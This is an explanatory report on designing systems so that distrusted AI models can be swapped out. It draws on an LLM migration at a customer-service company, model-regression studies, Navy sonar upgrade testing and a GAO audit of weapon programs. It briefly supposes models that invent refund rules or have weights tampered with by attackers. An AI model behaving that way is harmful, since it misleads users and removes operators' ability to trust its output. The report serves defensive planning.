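# Modular open architectures as a way to replace untrustworthy AI components

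## What it takes to replace an AI component

A modular open architecture is a system design in which separate components connect through published interfaces, so the system's owner can change one component and leave the rest alone. Engineers developed the approach for ordinary hardware and software, largely to make upgrades cheaper and let more suppliers compete. It is also useful for AI, because an organization may stop trusting a model it has built into a working system and will then want to remove the model without shutting the system down.

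Verint Systems, which sells customer-service software, runs a system of this kind. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software passes a question and a set of source texts to a language model, which writes an answer from those texts, with citations. The system handles about 5.3 million chats a month in six regions of the world, and most of its users are call-center workers with a customer on the line. Verint had to replace the model, Claude 3 Haiku from the AI company Anthropic, because it was nearing its retirement date. An operator could also face a worse problem, such as a model that has started to invent refund rules or one that an attacker has altered. The call centers would still need answers the next day, and what the operator should put in the model's place would depend on what went wrong.

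### Four reasons for replacing a model

Sometimes the model produces wrong or harmful output because of how its developer trained it. The operator then needs a model without that fault. A corrected version from the same supplier may be enough, but a model closely related to the old one may have the same fault.

If an attacker has tampered with the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output), the best replacement may be a clean copy of the same model from a source the attacker never reached.

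A customer who distrusts its supplier, or is in a dispute with it, needs a model from a different supplier. Neither a clean copy of the current model nor the same supplier's next version is acceptable, however well it works. The customer also has to check whether the new supplier built its model from the first supplier's.

An operator may also have to replace a model it is satisfied with because the supplier is withdrawing it, which was Verint's problem. Casey and colleagues report that this happens to their company roughly every 12 months and affects every product built on the retiring model. In this case, a successor from the same supplier is welcome, and the more it resembles the old model, the better. The operator can also use the old model as a benchmark of acceptable quality. An operator whose model misbehaves cannot do this, because the old model's answers are in doubt.

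### Modularity and openness

Dividing a system into parts does not by itself make the parts replaceable. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) shows this by comparing two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, rotates each line so that every word comes first once, and lists the results alphabetically. In the conventional design, each processing step (input, rotation, sorting and output) was a module, and another module controlled them. The designers had to specify every interface before work began, but those interfaces were the formats in which the lines sat in memory, so storing the lines differently meant changing every module. In the other design, only one module depended on how the lines were stored. The others called its functions to get, say, the third character of the second word of line ten, so the same change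 in storage affected only that module.

Parnas called the principle information hiding. Each module hides some design decision from the others behind an interface that reveals as little as possible about how the module works. Modularity in this sense depends on how far the effects of a change spread. Modularity is easy to get slightly wrong. Parnas admitted to an error in the better design, where the rotation module was specified to produce its results in a fixed order. The rest of the program did not need that order, and requiring it ruled out some otherwise good replacements for the module.

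An open interface is a specification of how two components connect that is public or owned by the customer, so any supplier can build a replacement that fits. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, compares it to a wall socket that accepts an appliance of any brand in *DOD Needs Better Planning to Attain Benefits of Modular Open Systems* (2025). GAO says a system needs open standards only at key connections, such as those next to parts that are likely to change or fail, because a system can have hundreds or thousands of connections and using open standards at all of them would be costly. It also notes that a public interface may help an adversary look for weaknesses.

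A system can be modular without being open, and vice versa. If a manufacturer builds a drone from separable units but keeps the connector specification secret, the drone is modular, but only the manufacturer can supply its parts. If Parnas had published the memory formats of the conventional indexing program, any company could have written a module for it, but changing how the data was stored would still have meant rewriting every module. Both properties also come in degrees. NDIA's *Modular Open Systems Approach* (2020), a white paper from the US defense industry's trade association, says that each project has to find its own right levels of modularity and openness.

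US defense policy combines the two under the name modular open systems approach, or MOSA. Section 4401 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines it as a combined business and technical strategy that uses a modular design, with interfaces between major components. Someone must verify that those interfaces follow widely supported standards, where suitable ones exist, or that the supplier delivers them with machine-readable specifications and an explanation of what each field means. The architecture must let the program add, remove or replace components throughout the system's life, and the program must comply with the law on rights to technical data. Congress requires this of defense acquisition programs "to the maximum extent practicable", though auditors have found that programs apply it unevenly. In its guidebook on the policy, the Department of Defense (2025) advises, much as Parnas did, that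 programs keep a component's interface separate from its implementation so that the two can have separate life cycles.

The statute's stated purposes are incremental development, competition, innovation and interoperability, and they do not include addressing distrust of a component. The statute requires verification of the interfaces, but a component can conform perfectly to an interface and still do its job badly.

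MOSA mainly aims to prevent vendor lock-in, where a customer depends on a supplier because leaving would cost too much. GAO describes weapon systems that only one contractor can update or maintain. An open interface lowers only the switching costs that arise at the interface, and economists also count retraining, retesting and lost service as switching costs.

### The layers of an AI application

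Many AI applications now run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that its developer trained once for many uses. Changing the model can be as simple as changing a name in a line of code, but much of the cost of replacing it lies in the application around it, which has several layers. An interface standard covers few of them.

| Layer | What a change of model does to it | Does an interface standard cover it? |
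|---|---|---|
| Weights | The new model brings its own | No; the interface hides them |
| Programming interface, the format of requests and replies | Nothing, if both models support it | Yes |
| Prompts, the written instructions that go with each request | They still run, but their authors tuned them to the old model | Their format only |
| Tools, such as searches and databases that the model can call | The tools stay; the new model may use them at other moments or in other ways | The format of a call, not the decision to make one |
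| Fine-tuning, extra training on the operator's own examples | It goes with the old weights, though the operator can reuse the examples | No |
| Stored embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts for searching | The operator must compute them again if the model that made them goes | The storage format, not what the numbers mean |
| Tests | They stay useful if they check the job and not the old model's wording | No |
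| Users' habits, such as knowing which answers to double-check | Users have to learn the new model's weak spots | No |

Each layer causes more trouble in some applications than in others, and the evidence on prompts is mixed. Verint's engineers tried three methods of rewriting their prompt for one of the new models, and none clearly improved on the prompt they had written for Claude 3 Haiku. By contrast, *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to move a product's prompts to a new model for the first time. Verint had a single prompt with a narrow task, which may explain some of the difference.

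### Matching formats and matching behavior

A drop-in replacement is a component that can take another's place with no other change to the system. To qualify, a model must accept inputs and return outputs in the right formats. It must also be behaviorally compatible, meaning it does the job as the system needs it done.

Verint's tests show that a replacement model can meet an interface's requirements and still behave differently from the old model. Verint's system requires each reply in XML, a structured text format, with a flag for questions that the model cannot answer from its sources. Verint dropped two candidates, both from OpenAI, because they could not produce the XML consistently. The others returned valid replies but set the flag at very different rates. On the company's own test questions, Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer 11.7% of the time and Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese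 company Alibaba, 1.06%. This change was an improvement, because Qwen3-235B also got more answers right. Amazon's Nova Micro declined exactly as often as the old model but was right less often, by about 9 percentage points. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined less than its predecessor on the company's questions and more on a public test set. The interface could define the flag, as the MOSA statute would require, but not when a model should use it.

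In a larger experiment, reported in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They isolated the effect of the model by changing only its name in the request. They looked for regressions, cases that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Because a model's answers vary between tries, they counted a question only if the chance of a correct answer had moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three of their benchmarks. On the instruction-following benchmark, it rose by 1.9 points, but the new model did reliably better on 11.3% of the items and reliably worse on 8.3%. An operator who saw only the average would have considered this an upgrade, even if most of their work resembled the items on which the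 new model did worse.

A new model can also make more formatting errors while the substance of its answers barely changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the same benchmark under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when differences in surface formatting were ignored. A person reading the replies might not have noticed the change, but a program that needed the exact format would have failed more often.

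The differences can be even larger when a model makes decisions. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), two models from Meta's Llama family received the same 50 cases and the same decision format, and disagreed on 26. This exaggerates the disagreement a careful operator would face, because one model was far larger than the other and the smaller one approved 98% of the cases. Nearly all the disagreements were therefore cases that the larger model rejected and the smaller one approved.

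### Five conditions for a successful replacement

For a replacement to succeed, someone must notice the fault and trace it to the component. An acceptable substitute must exist and fit the interface. The operator must be able to test the modified system in time, and to find and remove whatever the old component left behind.

Faults in an AI system can be harder to trace than early advocates of modular programming seemed to expect. Parnas quotes a 1970 textbook's claim that errors in a modular system "can be traced to specific system modules", but in a system like Verint's, a wrong answer may come from the model, the prompt, or a search that fetched the wrong source texts. Chance variation in a model's answers makes diagnosis harder still. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on small open models in which asking each question only once missed 42% of the questions where performance had changed, and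 wrongly indicated a change on 25% of those where it had not.

Whether a substitute is acceptable depends on who will use it. Verint considered only the eleven models that had passed its internal review of bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability, and five of them passed the tests. The company chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as its main replacement, with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work that involves files. Qwen3-32B was the only one of the five available in two of the regions outside the United States that Verint had to serve. A customer unwilling to use a Chinese model would have had no replacement in those two regions.

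Technical or legal problems with the interface can prevent a substitute from being used. The technical problems are sometimes easy to fix. Qwen3-32B also had trouble with Verint's XML at first, but adding a few examples to the prompt solved it. The legal problems need attention years ahead. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirement to Address Modular Open System Approach in Program Capabilities Development*, a major weapon program that uses MOSA cannot get approval to enter system development until the government has arranged for the intellectual property rights it needs in the interfaces. A companion section, *Requirements relating to availability of major system interfaces*, calls for documentation good enough for a third party to integrate its own components.

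Testing takes time that an operator in trouble may not have, so it helps to build the tests beforehand. Tursio cut its migrations from a couple of months to a couple of weeks once it had a structured procedure with a standing set of tests. Few operators seem to prepare this way. *When the Model Retires* (2026) matched code changes in open-source applications to model retirements, and 4.5% of those changes mentioned a test suite. Automated tests can also be wrong. The best automatic grader Verint tried passed an estimated 37.5% of the wrong answers on the company's own questions, and Verint had to have people grade a sample by hand to correct for these errors.

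The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because the old model is gone by the time it matters. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps and sessions, by swapping the model partway through a series of tasks. The new model inherited the record of the old one's work and tended to pick up its habits. A strong model that took over from a weak one mentioned the budget less often in shopping tasks and checked its work less, and its results got worse. Passing on a summary instead of the full record reduced the effect. In one pairing, it raised the strong model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9, still below its score with its own history. But when a weak model took over from a strong one, summarizing cut its score from 28.6 to 14.7, perhaps because the summary also left out useful information. These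 models differed in skill, and none was malicious. An operator who removes a model for tampering or misbehavior has a stronger reason to discard its records, but the replacement may be less capable for a while without them.

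## Submarine sonar upgraded faster than it was tested

Since the late 1990s, the US Navy has replaced the software and computers in its submarine sonar on a regular schedule, under a program called Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI). Advocates of open architecture often cite the program as a success. The components are mostly signal-processing programs rather than AI models, and the Navy replaced them to improve the sonar, not because it distrusted them. But unlike most AI systems, A-RCI has a public record, covering about two decades, of independent testers assessing whether the new components were better than the old ones.

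### A sonar designed for upgrades

In the mid-1990s, other countries' submarines became quieter, and the US Navy lost its advantage in detecting them by sound. It could not afford a development program on the Cold War scale, which would also have taken ten years or more. *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion* (A-RCI) (Boudreau, 2006) describes the existing sonar as a single integrated system that was slow and difficult to change. Boudreau wrote the case study for the Naval Postgraduate School, partly from interviews with people who had worked on A-RCI.

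The Navy kept the sensors, arrays of underwater microphones on the hull or towed behind the submarine. It replaced the specially built central processors with commercial computers and added middleware, a layer of software that lets the same sonar programs run on different machines. The Navy could then update the software and the computers on separate schedules. The program produced a new software version, called an Advanced Processing Build (APB), every year and chose new computers every two years. Each submarine received new software about every two years and new computers about every four. With the first version, crews could see the towed array's data at only one display station, instead of several as before.

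The Navy also changed how it selected components. Small companies, universities and government laboratories could all submit algorithms, and the prime contractor integrated the winners but no longer chose them. Reviewers from the fleet, the developers and the evaluators first compared the candidates on the same recordings of real submarines. The successful ones then went through a test as part of the whole processing chain and a trial at sea. Certifying the sonar for service was a separate step for the program office.

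### Savings and gains reported by the Navy

Most figures on A-RCI's success come from the people who ran the program. William Johnson, the deputy program manager, compared two early versions with the older AN/BQQ-5 sonar in a 2002 briefing that Boudreau reproduces. Using data from the towed array, operators detected the target 23% of the time with the old sonar, 49% with the 1998 version and 87% with the 2000 version, APB-00. False alarms fell by about 40%, and detections came 27 minutes earlier on average. These results came from recordings, and the Navy already considered the older sonar inadequate.

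Boudreau's cost figures also come from the Navy. He reports that processing cost one-sixtieth as much as it had with specially built processors. Some of this saving came from the falling price of computing, which the old design could not have exploited. For the whole life cycle, including development, production and maintenance, he gives a cost improvement of nearly five to one. That was a preliminary result from ten years of Navy data, which the Navy was still validating. In a shorter paper published six months earlier, Boudreau called the cost reduction "astounding" but gave no figures.

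In *The A-RCI Process*, Johnson (2004) credits the program's results to competition between ideas, cheap commercial processors and quick feedback from crews at sea. He also told Boudreau that training had once arrived up to three years after new equipment but by then arrived within days.

### What the operational tests found

The Pentagon distinguishes between developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing is meant to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements, according to the Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon. Operational testing examines how well ordinary crews can carry out their missions with the system in realistic conditions. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing and reports to Congress. The office rates a system "effective" if crews can accomplish the mission with it, and "suitable" if it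 is reliable and maintainable and comes with adequate training.

DOT&E began overseeing A-RCI in 2001 because the program was important and lacked adequate operational testing. According to DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion AN/BQQ-10(V) Sonar System* (2003), the Navy had deployed submarines with an early version that never completed its tests.

APB-00, the version that did so well on recordings, finished its operational tests in September 2003. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2004 that its main search functions reached 127%, 73% and 34% of three levels the Navy required. These results are consistent with Johnson's figures, which compared the sonar with its predecessor rather than with the Navy's requirements. DOT&E agreed that A-RCI was better than the sonars it replaced, though the advantage was less clear in some environments and in classifying and locating targets.

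DOT&E's findings on later versions were mixed. The number in each version's name is its year.

| Version | Installation and testing | DOT&E's findings | Source and fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| APB-01 to APB-03 | On more than 24 submarines in 2004 without operational tests; tests of APB-03 ended in 2006 | APB-03 was better than APB-00 in some respects, but not effective against diesel submarines or for avoiding mines | DOT&E, 2004; DOT&E, 2006 |
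| APB-04 | Installation began before the tests of November 2006 to June 2007 | Under-ice sonar effective but unreliable; new features "appear untapped" | DOT&E, 2007 |
| APB-06 | First submarine deployed in summer 2008, before tests were complete | Too few data to conclude that yearly upgrades improved the mission | DOT&E, 2008 |
| APB-07 | Deployed before tests ended in 2010 | No measurable improvement in preliminary results; tests of submarine hunting later judged inadequate | DOT&E, 2010; DOT&E, 2011 |
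| APB-09 | Installation began in 2010; tests ended in early fiscal 2012 | Performance "not improved or degraded" | DOT&E, 2012 |
| APB-11 | Tests ran from May 2013 to August 2014 | Overall performance unchanged, but operators did better on some measures and reliability improved | DOT&E, 2015 |
| APB-13 | Laboratory comparison with APB-11 began in August 2016 | Better than APB-11 and effective against moderately quiet submarines | DOT&E, 2018 |
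| APB-17 and APB-19 | Installation began in August 2019 and November 2020; operational tests began in 2022 | Too few data for even a preliminary assessment | DOT&E, 2022 |

The findings of no improvement are weaker evidence than they may seem, because several of the tests were too limited to detect a modest gain. DOT&E also said in fiscal 2008 that it believed the new functions should help a trained operator. The Navy may have been improving the sonar without being able to show it.

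DOT&E's latest article on the sonar is from fiscal 2022. Its *FY 2023 Annual Report*, *FY 2024 Annual Report* and *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) have none, so they do not show whether the Navy finished testing APB-17 and APB-19. Oversight may still have continued. DOT&E's *Oversight List* (2023) does not name the sonar separately, but it includes associated programs and the Virginia-class submarine, which uses the sonar.

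### Why testing fell behind

An operational test of a sonar needs a submarine, a trained crew, a suitable area of sea and often a second submarine as the target, and the Navy had other uses for its submarines. The Navy needed six attempts to complete a ten-day test of APB-00 because of real-world operations and equipment failures. It then tried to combine tests with fleet exercises, but in June 2005 the exercise took priority and the testers did not get adequate results, DOT&E reported that year. When the submarine force set submarines aside for testing in 2006, the Navy completed the overdue work on APB-03, so the delay had partly been a matter of priorities. But in fiscal 2017, bad weather and a lack of available submarines stopped one test of APB-13 three times, according to DOT&E, and in fiscal 2022 the Navy canceled a test of APB-19 because the submarine had a more important task.

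By fiscal 2010, the Navy was producing a new software version every two years instead of every year, but testing still lagged behind development. The tests of APB-09 ended in early fiscal 2012, too late for the results to be used in developing APB-11. DOT&E had recommended since fiscal 2004 that the Navy release each version when testing and crew training were complete, not on a fixed date.

Developmental tests were quicker, but they missed some serious faults. One of the main purposes of APB-09 was to better process data from the wide aperture array, one of the submarine's sensors. The new processing went through developmental testing, then performed poorly in the operational test because of software problems. The Navy wrote a fix, gave it limited developmental testing and sent it to the fleet, so submarines deployed with software that differed from the version in the operational test. The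 next version had a similar problem. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2013 that one array's active mode, which sends out sound and listens for echoes, had worked in the milder conditions of developmental testing but failed to detect contacts in the operational test.

Some problems involved how components worked together or how crews used the sonar. The architecture allowed APB-07 to run on two generations of computers, but APB-07 was reliable enough only on the newer one. In the tests of APB-07 and APB-09, crews did not use many of the new features consistently, and DOT&E called for better training. This fits poorly with Johnson's claim about training, unless the training material arrived quickly but did not teach crews enough.

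The Navy also measured success poorly. The requirement it adopted for APB-09 was based on the time between a target's sound appearing on the display and the operator identifying it. DOT&E pointed out that this favored short-range detections. A sonar that detected a submarine only at close range could score better than one that detected it faintly from far away, even though the second would give the crew more warning.

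The Navy later found a faster way to compare versions. In June 2018, it began playing recordings of foreign submarines to 20 fleet operators on both APB-13 and APB-15. Both versions received the same sounds, so differences in weather or target behavior could not affect the comparison, and the test did not need a submarine at sea. DOT&E recommended continuing these comparisons to supplement sea tests. They cannot fully replace sea tests because a recorded submarine does not react to the crew.

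### What an open interface does not speed up

Replacing a component involves installing it, checking that it works with the rest of the system and testing whether it does the job better than the old one. An open interface makes installation faster. It also makes the checks easier, because engineers have fewer connections to examine. But it does little to shorten the testing, which for the sonar required submarines, crews and time at sea.

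If installation becomes much faster and testing does not, the operator may never have test results for the version in use. Suppose the Navy installs a new version every two years and needs three years to test each one. By the time the results arrive, the crew has been using the next version for a year. The results may still help the developers, but the crew cannot use them to judge how far to trust its current sonar. Upgrading every year would make this worse unless the Navy also tested faster.

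### When to install a replacement before testing is complete

Boudreau argues that operational testing of the whole system is slow and expensive and may not be necessary for every upgrade. In 2005, the Navy's test command issued guidance on combining contractor, developmental and operational tests to find problems earlier.

DOT&E's findings partly support the Navy. The office repeatedly rated A-RCI above the sonars it replaced and credited the program with keeping its hardware from becoming obsolete. It reported no overall loss of mission performance from one version to the next, although reliability sometimes fell. Waiting for complete tests would have left some crews with the older sonar for years. If each upgrade is modest and another will follow in two years, a disappointing version does limited harm.

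The harm is smaller still if few submarines carry the new version. Johnson's briefing *Changes in Submarine Sonar* includes a technical panel's recommendation to develop prototypes alongside the existing systems and put a limited number on forward-deployed submarines. But by fiscal 2005, the Navy had put versions without adequate operational testing on more than 30 submarines.

This reasoning assumes that the old component is acceptable, so the operator can keep it during testing or go back to it if the new one disappoints. An operator who distrusts the old component can do neither, which can be a reason to replace it faster. If an attacker may control the old component, even a replacement that has passed only basic tests could be safer, especially if the operator limits what it can do and watches it closely. But the operator then needs another fallback, such as a manual procedure or an earlier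 version that is still trusted.

A result like APB-09's, with performance about the same as before, would be good news for an operator leaving a supplier over a dispute. An operator replacing a component that misbehaved also has to test the replacement for the same fault, under the conditions that cause it. If those conditions are rare, the replacement could work normally for months and still have the fault.

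## An audit of open architecture in twenty US weapon programs

In January 2025, GAO published an audit of open architecture in 20 US weapon programs. GAO asked the programs whether they were using MOSA and why, and read their planning documents. It did not check whether the designs complied, and most of the weapons were still in development, so there was little record of replacements to study.

### Thirty years of instructions to use open systems

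In 1994, the Pentagon's head of acquisition told the military services to use open standards in weapon electronics as far as practical. According to GAO's timeline, the Pentagon's Inspector General reported in 2000 that programs had not fully applied the policy in their planning, and GAO found in 2003 that programs developing weapons rarely used open systems. In 2004, the Pentagon ordered programs to brief their superiors on the modular open systems approach (MOSA) and to justify any decision not to use it. In 2013, GAO still found only limited use in uncrewed aircraft.

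Congress then made the policy a legal requirement. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2017 requires major programs approved to enter technology or system development after January 1, 2019, to use MOSA to the maximum extent practicable. Major programs are generally those expected to spend more than $525 million on development or $3.065 billion on procurement, in 2020 dollars. The fiscal 2021 act extended the requirement to all other acquisition programs, including "middle-tier" programs, a faster route for prototypes and weapons that the services want within five years.

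A major program can still enter system development without MOSA if the official who approves it determines in writing that MOSA is not practicable. GAO reads the law as giving programs flexibility over whether and how to use MOSA.

### What 14 programs meant by MOSA

GAO chose recent programs, which the new laws should have affected most. Nine were major programs, and 11 were middle-tier programs, up to three of the newest from each service. GAO left out highly classified programs and those in litigation. Because this was not a random sample, the results do not show how common MOSA is across all US weapons.

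Fourteen of the 20 programs reported using MOSA to at least some extent: five of the nine major programs and nine of the 11 middle-tier ones. All six Army programs were among them.

These programs planned very different open architectures. The Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, a tilt-rotor, had the most thorough approach. Its planners studied what made existing aircraft expensive to maintain, developed an open architecture with industry and universities, and scored bidders partly on the quality of their MOSA. The Army's Improved Turbine Engine Program focused on how the engine connects to the aircraft, so that it would fit aircraft from different manufacturers. This should make it easier to replace the whole engine, but not necessarily a part inside it. The Space Force gave its new satellites common communication interfaces so that other companies could compete to supply the next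 ones.

GAO relied on the programs' own accounts of whether they used MOSA. Those accounts warrant some caution, because GAO found in 2023 that more than half of the major programs using MOSA reported no plans to verify before production that their systems conformed to it. A program that skips this check may discover a faulty interface only when a second supplier tries to build to it, when fixing it could mean changing weapons already in service.

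### Plans that did not name the replaceable parts

A program has to decide early which parts it will want to replace, because engineers must design a boundary around each one. GAO warns that a program that leaves this until later will either pay for redesign or miss its MOSA goals. The law therefore requires major programs to identify these parts in their planning documents.

Most of the 14 programs did not cover everything GAO looked for. Only four named the minimum set of major components in their request for proposals, the document that tells bidders what the government wants. The legal requirements for these documents apply only to major programs, but GAO checked middle-tier programs for two of the same elements to gauge how well they had planned.

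| Program | Acquisition strategy | Request for proposals | Systems engineering plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-7A radar aircraft (Air Force, middle-tier) | Listed the subsystems and named an interface standard | Specified the components the contractor must develop | Not required |
| Precision Strike Missile (Army, major) | Identified the components and possible later additions | Did not mention MOSA | Listed the major components |
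| Constellation-class frigate (Navy, major) | Gave general principles only | Gave general aims only | Said the contractor would have to study MOSA for some systems |

A program with gaps in its paperwork may still have an open design. The Army's missile contractor signed an agreement that required MOSA, although the request for proposals had not mentioned it. Officials from other programs said they had recorded their decisions in briefing slides or engineering software. But the senior officials responsible for reviewing the plans told GAO that they had limited capacity to check the sections on MOSA and left this to subordinates. Scattered records could also cause trouble much later, when an operator needs to know which parts can be removed and the people who made the decisions have left.

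### Decisions without a cost-benefit analysis

None of the 20 programs could show GAO a formal analysis of MOSA's costs and benefits, and Pentagon policy did not explicitly require one. Officials from three of the programs that declined MOSA said it seemed too expensive, but they had not formally compared its cost with what it might save over the weapon's life. GAO notes that buying a weapon may account for only 30% of its life-cycle cost. Most of the rest goes to operating and maintaining it, where MOSA is supposed to save money. Pentagon engineering officials told GAO that program offices trying to field a system focus more on short-term costs.

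Some costs are easy to overlook. Industry groups develop many open standards and charge for access to them, and programs have to buy their licenses separately, which burdens small programs more.

The evidence that MOSA saves money is also thin. Pentagon officials knew of no widely accepted way to estimate its costs and benefits. They gave GAO two analyses, both with limitations. One was a consultant's study for Army aviation, which generally supported the claim of savings but had not been validated. The other came from an Air Force graduate program. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office cited savings from upgrades to the P-8A patrol aircraft and to submarine combat systems, but GAO gives no figures for them. The audit covers adoption and planning, so it doesn't show whether MOSA delivers the promised savings.

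Better evidence may take years to appear. In June 2025, GAO reported that major programs expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability, 18 months longer than in the previous year's assessment. At that pace, a program that began when the legal duty took effect in 2019 would deliver its first weapons around 2030, and upgrades would come later. Middle-tier programs are meant to be faster, but ExecutiveGov reported that none of the seven former middle-tier programs in that assessment was ready for production or fielding. These delays have many possible causes and are not evidence for or against MOSA.

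### Two missiles from one design

The Navy's Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile-Extended Range (AARGM-ER) is an updated version of an older missile that attacks enemy radars. The Air Force is modifying the AARGM-ER's design to make its own missile, the Stand-in Attack Weapon. The Navy program declined to use MOSA, while the Air Force program adopted it.

Navy officials told GAO that the AARGM-ER program did not have enough money for MOSA, and they could not recall whether anyone had analyzed the business case. They said that munitions programs do not usually expect MOSA to reduce maintenance costs, because each missile is used only once, but acknowledged that MOSA would make upgrades faster when threats or technology changed. The program did not obtain the data rights it would have needed for MOSA, so later upgrades may take longer and attract fewer competitors.

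The Air Force program at first planned something similar, repackaging the AARGM-ER's existing systems in a shape that fits inside an F-35A. The service's acquisition leaders rejected the plan because every upgrade would require extensive work to fit new parts into a proprietary design. They told the program to use the Weapon Open Systems Architecture, an Air Force standard that divides a munition into modules by function. The connections between modules must follow open standards or government-owned specifications. The Air Force takes a similar approach to the software of its combat drones.

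Because the two missiles share a design, differences in engineering probably do not explain the opposite decisions. The Air Force program had a direct order from its leaders, and only it requested and received funding for MOSA. But the comparison does not show which service was right. Air Force officials expect MOSA to make development slower and more expensive but to make later changes much cheaper. A fair test would make the same upgrade to both missiles and compare the time and cost.

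The Air Force's decision could also make MOSA cheaper for other programs. Officials have prepared both standard contract language for the architecture and tools that check whether a missile's interfaces will accept parts built to it. Some companies have begun including the standard in bids to the Navy without being asked.

### The B-52 radar and the cost of adding MOSA late

The Air Force is putting a modern radar on the B-52, a bomber that is almost 70 years old. The program first planned to use MOSA so that the radar could accept new technology through 2050 and beyond. It was then told to use an existing radar to reduce development costs. That radar was already in production for several other aircraft, and its design was proprietary. The program estimated that adding MOSA would cost $40 million to $60 million, decided it could not afford this after a funding cut, and dropped the idea. Officials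 also feared that the extra work would delay the radar.

The radar fell 10 months behind schedule anyway, because of test failures and other factors. GAO does not attribute the delay to the decision on MOSA, and redesigning the radar might well have lengthened the delay.

The decision may have been sensible, but the program had only an informal analysis to support it. Whether $40 million to $60 million is too much depends on how often the Air Force will want to change the radar and how much MOSA would save each time. GAO reports no estimate of those savings from the program. As an illustration, the Air Force would need eight to 12 upgrades to recover the cost if MOSA saved $5 million per upgrade, but only two or three if it saved $20 million.

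Adding MOSA to an existing design is expensive. Engineers have to separate parts that were designed to work together and then retest the result. The government may also have to buy rights to the interfaces from a supplier that has no competitor. In a 2023 Pentagon survey, programs named both the engineering and the data rights as costs of conversion.

An early decision can also limit later programs. The Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike, a hypersonic missile, uses a flight vehicle from an earlier prototype that did not use MOSA. Officials concluded they did not have time to change this. The Navy now plans to include some aspects of MOSA in later versions, which GAO says may require costly redesign.

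A program can still add open interfaces to part of an existing system. The B-52 radar program used them for its displays and for the equipment that distributes information, so those parts may be easier to replace than the radar itself.

Sometimes replacing parts would be impractical even with a modular design. Officials from a Space Force program for two weather satellites said upgrading them after launch would cost too much. Pentagon engineering officials replied that other satellite programs could still reuse the components. Reuse could save money on future satellites, but it would not help an operator with a faulty part already in orbit.

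### Why data rights matter as much as engineering

A modular radar may be easy to remove, but if only its manufacturer has the right to use the interface specification, the government cannot give another company the information needed to build a replacement. The government must then buy the rights, pay to have the interface reverse-engineered, or keep the supplier.

The government's rights to technical data usually depend on who paid for the development. It has unlimited rights to data that it paid for in full and narrower rights to data that a company developed with its own money. Under the fiscal 2017 act, however, when a major interface is part of a MOSA, the government can generally obtain the right to use the interface's technical data for government purposes even if the company paid for all the development. In that case, it must negotiate reasonable compensation.

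In October 2024, the Pentagon was still drafting the regulations to implement this and related laws, work that had begun in 2012. Industry groups objected that its proposals would make programs acquire more rights than they needed. The concern is reasonable, because excessive demands can raise prices or discourage companies from bidding.

GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (September 2025) shows what can happen when a program lacks the data rights it needs. All five programs GAO studied had weapons already in service and depended on single suppliers for some maintenance. GAO chose programs with known data-rights problems, so the sample does not show how common those problems are. But in a separate Pentagon survey of more than 200 programs, half of those that responded said shortfalls in data or rights had hindered competitive buying or in-house maintenance.

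For over a decade, maintainers of the F/A-18 fighter have been unable to buy the data rights for certain radio-frequency cables. Only one company can make the cables, and reverse engineering them would cost too much, so maintainers take them from grounded aircraft. Timing matters a great deal in getting data rights, as the Army's Stryker armored vehicle shows. The Army never obtained unlimited rights to the base vehicle's data, and in 2024 it gave the manufacturer a noncompetitive five-year support contract worth about $534 million. It did better with a new weapon system for the Stryker, obtaining a complete technical package by favoring bidders that offered more data rights while companies were still competing for the contract.

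The government may be in a better position to replace a part with a different one than to repair it. A repairer may need to know how the manufacturer makes the part, but the law excludes detailed manufacturing data from the government's unlimited rights to maintenance data. The supplier of a different part mainly needs to know what the part must do and how it connects, and the government has unlimited rights to this "form, fit, and function" data.

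These rights are of little use if the data never arrives or is marked with the wrong restrictions. F/A-18 officials checked 5% of the documents in each delivery and rejected about 80% of deliveries because the contractor had marked them improperly. The Pentagon's Inspector General found that the Air Force lacked reasonable assurance that it had obtained the rights it intended, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdog Flags Gaps in Air Force's Data License Use*.

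### How open interfaces can help attackers

GAO warns, based on what program officials told it, that public interfaces may help adversaries. An attacker can learn from a specification which messages a component accepts and in what form, then build a copy of the connection and practice on it. If many weapons use the same standard, one flaw in it could affect all of them. GAO says that programs may need extra security planning but gives no example of an attack that an open interface made easier.

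An interface can be open to suppliers without being public. The Air Force's munitions standard allows government-owned specifications, which the government could share only with approved companies. This would reduce the risk, but might also reduce the number of potential suppliers.

Keeping an interface proprietary does not protect the operator from the company that designed it. If the operator distrusts that company, or if an attacker has stolen its files, the secrecy mainly hinders the companies that could supply a replacement.

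### Changes up to late 2026

By late 2026, GAO considered three of its 14 recommendations implemented and the other 11 open. It closed the three because the Pentagon, the Army and the Navy had each issued or updated a guidebook. The Air Force expected to finish its updates by March 2027. The Navy said in August 2026 that it had received no dedicated money for using MOSA across the service.

The Pentagon agreed to all 14 recommendations but later changed its approach to two. In June 2026, an official told GAO that the Pentagon was not working on a method for estimating MOSA's costs and benefits. It also planned to stop setting requirements for MOSA in policy. Instead, its leaders would make clear that they expected every program to use MOSA, and specialists would work out the details.

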